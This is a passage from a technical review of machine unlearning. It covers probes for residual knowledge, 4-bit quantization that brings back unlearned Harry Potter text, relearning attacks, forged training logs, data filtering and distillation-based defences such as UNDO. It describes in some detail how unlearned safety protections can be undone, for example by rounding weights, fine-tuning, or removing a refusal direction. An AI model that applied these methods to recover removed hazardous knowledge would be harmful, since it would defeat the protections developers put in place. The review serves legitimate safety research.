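| Negative preference optimization | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The retrained model is an important control because a question about an author usually contains the author's name. A probe might therefore recognise the forgotten authors from their names, even in a model that had never learned about them. The score of 0.002 suggests this did not happen. The ranking of methods by residual knowledge was the same for Gemma and Qwen models.

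The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures, which are inconsistent with the definitions. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y; B), the information in the original model's activations, which is the same for every unlearning method. For Llama, however, the sum is 0.63 for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so some of these estimates must be wrong by a sizeable amount. Goel and colleagues warn that their estimator gives only a lower bound on the shared information. A high residual-knowledge score is therefore a reason to reject an unlearned model, but a low score isn't enough to accept one.

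Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack. One attack fine-tuned the models on a few harmless examples, and the other removed a direction associated with refusal from their activations. The correlation between residual knowledge and the attack's success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data gave lower correlations, 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for removing the direction. The paper's text describes these numbers as regression coefficients, but if they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in success. Residual knowledge may not be what makes the attacks work, because a method that barely changes the weights could leave more information behind and also be easier to reverse.

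The researchers also used the two probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the probes on the original and unlearned models give to "forgotten", the risk score is

½ · (p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

For one question about a forgotten author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, which gave a score of 0.82, while for another they were 0.95 and 0.17, which gave 0.12. Declining high-risk questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered its general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49. But computing the score requires activations from the original model for every question, so the developer would have to keep running that model, which still contains the data.

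### Recognising altered versions of forgotten images

Image classifiers allow a test that uses only outputs. A classifier can recognise an image it never trained on if it has seen enough similar ones, so recognising a forgotten image doesn't prove that the model remembers it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, therefore compared the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten images. They also altered each image slightly, because two models that agree on the original may disagree on a version with a little noise. For an image x with the correct label y, their measure of residual knowledge is

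r = P(unlearned model gives y for x′) / P(retrained model gives y for x′),

where x′ is a random altered version of x within a chosen distance.

Suppose the retrained model recognises 75 of 100 noisy versions of a photograph of an aeroplane. If the unlearned model recognises 90, then r = 1.2, which suggests that some influence of the photograph remains. If it recognises 30, then r = 0.4, and the model has over-unlearned, since it does worse than one that was never trained on the photograph.

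Two different models can have an r of 1, although Hsu and colleagues write that only identical models can. Each model might recognise 75 versions, but not the same 75. The average over many images can also mislead, because even a difference as small as 1 versus 3 correct answers out of 100 gives a ratio of 3.

One of their theorems supports the idea that small alterations matter. Suppose the images are points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the models disagree on at least half of its surface. Then the share of points within a distance τ of some disagreement is at least

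1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2).

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With that many dimensions, if the models disagree on half of the sphere, more than 98% of points lie within 0.05 of a disagreement. That assumption is strong, and the theorem covers any disagreement, including cases where the retrained model is right and the unlearned model is wrong.

In the main experiment, the researchers made classifiers forget half of the training images in one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the share of forgotten images that each model recognised when no noise was added. Dividing this by the retrained model's share gives a rough version of r. Relearning time is the number of passes through the forgotten images a model needed to bring its loss on them within 5% of the original model's.

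| Method | Forgotten images recognised | Ratio without noise | Relearning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 90.5% | 1.00 | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining images | 100% | 1.10 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layers | 100% | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Retraining only the last layers from scratch | 98.9% | 1.09 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning with random noise in the updates | 89.3% | 0.99 | 20.7 |
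| SCRUB (distillation that penalises agreement on forgotten images) | 87.6% | 0.97 | over 30 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with training on the remaining images) | 86.0% | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| RURK | 85.4% | 0.94 | over 30 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.6% | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| SSD (shrinking weights important for forgotten images) | 33.6% | 0.37 | 7.3 |

The original model's ratio stayed above 1 with noise. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network or its last layers left the ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent and SSD gave ratios below 1 even without noise. Only a little over 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge under small alterations.

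Hsu and colleagues propose RURK, which fine-tunes the model on the remaining images and penalises it for recognising altered versions of the forgotten ones. It kept the ratio closer to 1 than similar methods did at small distances and pushed it lower at larger ones. The researchers consider ratios below 1 more tolerable than ratios above 1. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop the model recognising someone, but unusually poor performance on certain photographs could also reveal that somebody had asked for their removal.

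The ratio r depends on both the model and how researchers alter the images. In a smaller experiment, most methods had ratios above 1 with random noise. With a stronger search for alterations that change a model's prediction, several of them, including gradient ascent and NegGrad+, had ratios near 1.

### Rounding the weights

The simplest of these disturbances is quantization, which developers already use to reduce a model's memory needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can bring back text that a language model had apparently unlearned. Basic quantization only rounds the weights, so it cannot teach the model anything.

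For a group of weights and N bits, the rounded value of a weight w is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight in the group is 0.8, and unlearning changes another weight from 0.32 to 0.29. With 4 bits, the step size Δ is 0.8/8 = 0.1. Both the old and new weights round to 0.3, so rounding cancels the update. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.8/128 = 0.00625. The old weight rounds to 0.31875 and the new one to 0.2875, so rounding roughly preserves the update.

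Unlearning updates are often small because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that popular tests of unlearning use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B. They conclude that the original and unlearned models become nearly the same after 4-bit rounding.

Their main experiments used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. To measure memorisation, they gave the model the start of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the real text. These are the scores for the books.

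| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping other outputs close to the original's | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimization, with training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
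| Negative preference optimization, keeping other outputs close to the original's | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 4 bits hardly changed the retrained model's score, so rounding alone doesn't make a model recite Harry Potter. The high scores after unlearning must come from what the original model had learned. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods that try to preserve other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

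For the third method in the table, the paper gives 13% and 89%. The first is 13.0/99.8, where 99.8 is the original model's score at full precision. The second appears to be 75.6/85.3, where 85.3 is the original model's score after rounding. Dividing by 99.8 instead would give 76%. The 13% does not indicate that unlearning failed here, because the retrained model scored slightly higher.

Gradient ascent alone showed no recovery, but only because it destroyed the model, which also scored 0 on questions about material it was supposed to keep. The model unlearned with gradient difference recovered little of the exact text, but its score on questions about the books rose from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the original model's 36.8 after rounding. Two quantization methods more advanced than basic rounding gave similar results on the news articles.

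The small-update explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that a change to a weight must exceed Δ to survive rounding, but a much smaller change can survive if it crosses a rounding boundary. With Δ = 0.1, for example, a change from 0.251 to 0.249 moves the rounded weight from 0.3 to 0.2, which magnifies the update 50 times. Over many weights, these magnified changes could on average make up for the ones that rounding cancels. The recovery therefore suggests that unlearning depended on many precise adjustments, and that replacing them with a few large jumps did not have the same effect.

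### Making unlearning survive rounding

Larger updates are the obvious remedy. SURE, Zhang and colleagues' own method, raises the learning rate but changes only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forgotten text. Combined with a version of gradient ascent that keeps other outputs close to the original model's, SURE reduced the 4-bit score on passages from the books from 75.6 to 16.4. But the model's score on related material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. When SURE was combined with gradient difference, the model scored almost zero on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge.

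*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole unlearning update into a LoRA addition and reports that this can preserve the update after 4-bit rounding. If a developer released the addition as a separate file, anyone could remove it and undo the unlearning. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the curvature of the loss to find weights that are sensitive to rounding, and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. It reports more durable forgetting with several unlearning methods.

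*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports results for another method, MASC. On the news articles, 4-bit rounding raised its score for exact text by 4.7 points, to 5.8, and its score for factual questions by 9.4 points, to 28.8. On the books, both scores fell slightly. The news scores still recovered, but by much less than in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Surviving quantization doesn't show that a method has removed anything, because a larger update can hide a fact more durably without erasing it. In the earlier two-weight model, the drop in g from 1 to 0 is large enough to survive rounding, but m still stores the fact.

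### Why the measures disagree

These studies use "residual knowledge" to mean different things. For Goel and colleagues, it is information about which texts a developer wanted the model to forget. For Hsu and colleagues, it is a ratio of two recognition rates, which can be high or low for reasons unrelated to memory of a particular image. The quantization experiments recover the text itself or answers to questions about it.

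Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ratio of 0.43 for gradient ascent suggests the model had forgotten too much. Yet it relearned the images in one pass, while the retrained model needed about 17. An attack that guesses which images a model trained on also labelled all the forgotten images as training data, compared with 77.5% for the retrained model. These results make sense if gradient ascent changed the outputs a lot but the weights very little, as it did in the two-layer networks.

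The results for RMU are more puzzling. In Goel and colleagues' audit, RMU left the least residual knowledge, and gradient difference left four times as much. In Deeb and Roger's test with random birthdays, however, retraining recovered much more after RMU than after gradient difference. Both experiments used invented facts that models had learned through fine-tuning, but the models, data and settings differed.

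RMU's low residual score is hard to explain given the audit's focus on membership. RMU gives texts on the forgotten subject nearly the same activations, so a probe should easily recognise them. A probe can also recognise them from the original model's activations, so the two probes should agree and the score should be high. In any case, a model can recognise that a question is about a forgotten author without retaining anything the author wrote.

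Even a trace of the content itself might not affect what the model can output. Goel and colleagues found that the traces correlate with successful attacks, which suggests that they matter, but an intervention would be a better test. Researchers could remove from the unlearned model's activations the direction that both probes use, then repeat the attacks. If the attacks worked equally well, they would not depend on the information that the probes had found. Quantization gives more direct evidence of usable information, because the model outputs the forgotten text after its weights are rounded.

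## Comparison with models that never learned the material

In the rounding experiments, even a model retrained without the Harry Potter books could predict some of the words in them, so a score of zero is the wrong target for unlearning. The usual standard is a reference model retrained from scratch on everything except the material to be removed. It learns what it can from the remaining data, but it cannot contain anything that came only from the removed material.

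### What it means to match a retrained model

Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of examples are random. Two models retrained on the same data will therefore differ, and formal definitions compare distributions of models instead of single ones. Let D be the training data and F the part to be forgotten. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. For every set S of possible models, the definition known as (ε, δ)-unlearning requires that

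P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same distribution. Suppose instead that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and that 10% of retrained models would complete a certain sentence correctly. Then between about 9.0% and 11.1% of unlearned models must do so.

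Retraining meets this definition by construction, but it takes a lot of computation. One way to reduce the computation is to split the data into separate parts, train a network on each and combine their answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one record means retraining only one of the 20 networks. Approximate methods change the weights directly. One records the update that each example caused during training and later subtracts it. This is fast, but it doesn't remove the example's influence on later updates.

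Nobody can measure a whole distribution of large language models, so researchers usually train one reference model, if they can afford it, and compare its outputs with those of the unlearned model.

### Why weights cannot prove removal

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) consider a dishonest developer who claims to have retrained a model without somebody's data but hasn't changed the model. To support the claim, the developer shows an auditor a training log that lists the weights at each step and the batch of examples that led to the next. The auditor repeats the steps and accepts the log if the results match closely enough. Some tolerance is necessary because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently.

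The developer can fake such a log because each step depends only on the average gradient of the batch:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient for example i, b is the batch size and η is the learning rate. A batch with gradients 1 and 5 has the same average, 3, as a batch with gradients 2 and 4. If the example with gradient 5 belongs to the person who asked for deletion, the developer can list the second batch instead, and the step still leads to the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging.

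Large batches are easier to substitute for one another. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ², the chance that a batch's average lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²), where b is the batch size. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two averages within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so most large batches are nearly interchangeable. The deleted example may still have had an effect, because errors of 0.00001 that all point in the same direction would add up to 0.1 over 10,000 steps.

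Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any error tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one whose training log the developer could forge with entirely different examples. The theorem assumes that examples are independent draws from one distribution, that training averages over batches, and that the developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data. In a small test with a classifier of handwritten digits, replacing batches of 1,000 images introduced an error of about 0.000001 per step. They conclude that unlearning can only be defined by the procedure a developer follows, and that outsiders have to check that the developer followed it.

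Later work suggests that forging is harder in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that existing attacks do not reproduce gradients closely enough, so an auditor could easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives an upper bound of ε^((d−r)/2) on the size of the set of data that would work, where d is the dimension of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on how the gradients vary. If ε = 0.01 and d − r = 20, the bound is 10⁻²⁰, so a forger would be very unlikely to find suitable data by chance. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data, and proposes defences against two known forging methods.

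The argument doesn't undermine the (ε, δ) definition, which compares what two procedures produce over many runs and doesn't rely on one set of weights as proof. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could also rig the choice of batches, so an auditor would have to check that too. But forging matters more for a legal right to deletion than for residual knowledge, because a model with the same weights can do the same things whichever dataset the developer used.

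### Why the order of training matters

Unlearning methods for large language models often avoid using the retained data because there is so much of it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call a method local if it uses only gradients from the material to be forgotten. They argue that local methods cannot in general match retraining without that material, because the result of unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned things.

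Their theorem is about linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage penalises large changes from the previous weights. The models end up with slightly different weights. If the initial difference is Δ₀, then after t steps of gradient ascent the difference is

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)^t Δ₀,

where X contains the k forgotten inputs and η is the step size. The answers being unlearned are the same for both models, so they cancel out. Each step stretches the part of the difference that lies along the forgotten inputs, and the models' predictions diverge exponentially.

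For example, suppose each model has one weight and the only forgotten input is 1. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies the difference between the two models' weights by 1.1. If the weights start at 0.9 and 0.8, they are about 11.7 apart after 50 steps. At least one of them is then more than 5.8 away from the retrained model's weight, whatever that weight is.

Part of this result comes from gradient ascent, which has no natural stopping point here and would magnify a small difference from any source. The theorem also guarantees a mismatch only after enough steps, and a developer might stop earlier.

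The experiments are more relevant to practice. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, which covered general instructions, invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other datasets always stayed in the same order. Leaving out the refusals would therefore produce the same retrained model in all four cases. The researchers then used three local methods to unlearn the refusals. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by these amounts:

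| When the model learned the refusals | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had only just learned them, although the paper mentions only one exception. In the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

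The training order can also affect what the model forgets. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model learned two differently worded unsafe replies to each of 40 requests, and the researchers applied unlearning to one wording. Only that wording became less likely in four of the six training orders, while both became less likely in the other two.

Yu and colleagues measured how far the models moved apart, not how far each was from a retrained model. That is enough for their main claim, because models that behave very differently cannot all match the same retrained model. But every model made one pass through the forgotten data, and stopping each at a different point might close some of the gap between them. The claim also excludes methods that use retained data, such as gradient difference and RMU, and methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training or rely on certified procedures.

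### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer can avoid these problems by filtering the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on areas of biology that could be misused, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

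The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

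The filtered models resisted relearning much better than models protected after training. They still showed substantial resistance after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. Models protected by circuit breaking, which redirects a model's activations on the unwanted subject somewhat as RMU does, lasted less than a tenth as long. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also show how fast a model learns the subject for the first time, the kind of baseline that Deeb and Roger lacked for historical dates.

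O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. However, they did not train their models to compete with the best of their size, and the loss could be larger for more capable models. A filter that drops one document in twelve probably also removes a good deal of harmless biology. The researchers also tried adding documents with false biology to make relearning harder, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

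Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning the material, but filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of them withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage used together.

### Matching the outputs and starting again

A developer who has already trained a model would have to repeat the training to benefit from filtering. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether making the existing model behave like a filtered one is enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until their output probabilities almost matched.

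When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. A model can therefore match a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly and still have residual knowledge in its weights.

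An English-only model isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to make the teacher. They used one of three methods to unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled the resulting model into a student with random starting weights. The student relearned the material much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The distillation text needed no labels, and the unlearning step used less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The teacher's quality affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher got only 62% of the retained problems right, and its student was less resistant.

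Training a new student costs about as much as the original training. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The student starts from

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. If a weight is 0.5 and its noise is 0.2, then α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212.

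Lee and colleagues measured UNDO's robustness by how much of the gap between ordinary unlearning and data filtering it closed. Suppose that after a relearning attack, a model with ordinary unlearning gets 80% of multiplications right, a filtered model 20% and an UNDO model 35%. UNDO has closed 45 of the 60 percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

More damage made models more robust, but the repair took longer. In the language test, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even α = 0.2 helped. In arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to improve robustness meaningfully. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. That figure seems to exclude training the original model, so UNDO takes less compute only for a developer who already has that model.

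Results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The researchers had the resources to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. With α = 0.25, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's score on a general exam fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short distillation, an explanation that is plausible but untested at this scale.

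They also set β to 0 for this model, so the damage only shrank every weight by a quarter. Anyone could undo that by scaling the weights back up, as in Stone and Jupp's linear networks. The extra protection must therefore have come mostly from the distillation that followed.

### Why students don't inherit the hidden ability

Distillation did not pass on Korean in this study, although soft labels can carry memorised facts and lists of numbers can carry a preference for owls. The experiments differ in several ways, even though Alex Cloud led the work on owls and helped lead this study.

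| | Recovering memorised labels | Passing on a preference | Distilling after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's starting weights | Usually the same architecture as the teacher | Usually the same model as the teacher | Random, or a damaged copy of the teacher |
| Temperature | Varied, with more copying at higher values | None, because the student trains on sampled text | None listed |
| Amount of data | Soft labels for a large share of the memorised items | Thousands of number lists | About 2 billion tokens in the language test |
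| Teacher's outputs | Still give the memorised labels | Still show the preference | Suppressed on the unwanted material |

The last row probably matters most. Behrens and Zdeborová's teacher still produced the held-out labels when given those inputs, so a student that copied its outputs well enough would produce them too. Lee and colleagues' teacher no longer predicted Korean text, and about half of the distillation text was Korean, so a student that copied this teacher perfectly would be bad at Korean. The ability remained in the teacher's weights, which the student never received.

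However, suppression doesn't always remove the information from the probabilities. One of the three unlearning methods trained the teacher to give every token the same probability. The teacher's average loss on Korean was then 12.38, close to the 12.45 that uniform guessing among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give. Gradient difference raised the loss to 35.1, which corresponds to a typical probability below 10⁻¹⁵ for the correct next token, far lower than under uniform guessing. Someone with the exact probabilities might therefore be able to narrow down the correct token by looking for tokens with unusually low ones.

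This resembles dark knowledge in Hinton's sense, but ordinary distillation would transmit little of it. At a temperature of 1, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and the student gives it 10⁻¹⁰, the student gets almost no gradient from the difference. A higher temperature would make such differences count for more. Lee and colleagues list no temperature among their settings, so they probably used 1.

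Starting weights may also help explain the result. Subliminal learning is usually strongest when student and teacher start from the same weights, and a student with new random weights lacks this shared start. An UNDO student with a small α, however, starts close to its teacher. The theorem on subliminal learning suggests that matching the teacher's outputs would then pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, possibly including those behind the suppressed ability. This could be one reason why small values of α give less protection, although the old weights that survive the damage are a simpler explanation.

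A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. The language student had about 100 million weights and received a full set of probabilities for each of about 2 billion tokens. In Behrens and Zdeborová's simplest networks, that many soft labels would be more than enough to work out all of the teacher's weights, but deeper networks don't learn by solving for them this way.

No one has tested whether individual facts leak from teacher to student. Korean and multiplication are broad abilities, and a student could pick up a few private records without relearning either ability noticeably faster. A direct test would be to make a teacher unlearn random birthdays, distil it at several temperatures and from different starting weights, then use Deeb and Roger's relearning test on the student.

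### Working out what is missing

Even an unlearned model that perfectly matches the retrained model may still give the fact a developer wanted to remove, because a model can sometimes derive a missing fact from others. Suppose a developer removes every statement that Anna was born in 1950 but keeps one that she turned 30 during 1980. A model retrained without the removed statements can still work out the year if it can subtract. The standard only requires removing the influence of those statements, so an unlearned model could also give the year and meet the standard exactly.

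The developer could also remove Anna's age, but may have good reason to keep it. Making the model worse at subtraction would do far more damage. Training it to avoid this one inference would probably be a superficial change that further fine-tuning could undo.

Skills raise the same problem. A model that has lost multiplication but reasons well could still find 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens. Many skills also have both harmful and harmless uses. A model that writes secure code needs to understand security flaws, and that understanding could help it find flaws to exploit.

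The objection that an unlearned model may have derived an answer rather than retained it is weak for arbitrary facts, because reasoning alone can't produce a stranger's phone number or the result of an experiment that could have gone either way. The objection is stronger in subjects where a few principles imply a great deal, and it grows stronger as models get better at reasoning. To distinguish derivation from residual knowledge, researchers could give the unlearned model and a model retrained without the removed data the same time to reason about a question. If both reach the answer, the unlearned model's success isn't evidence that the removed data left a trace.
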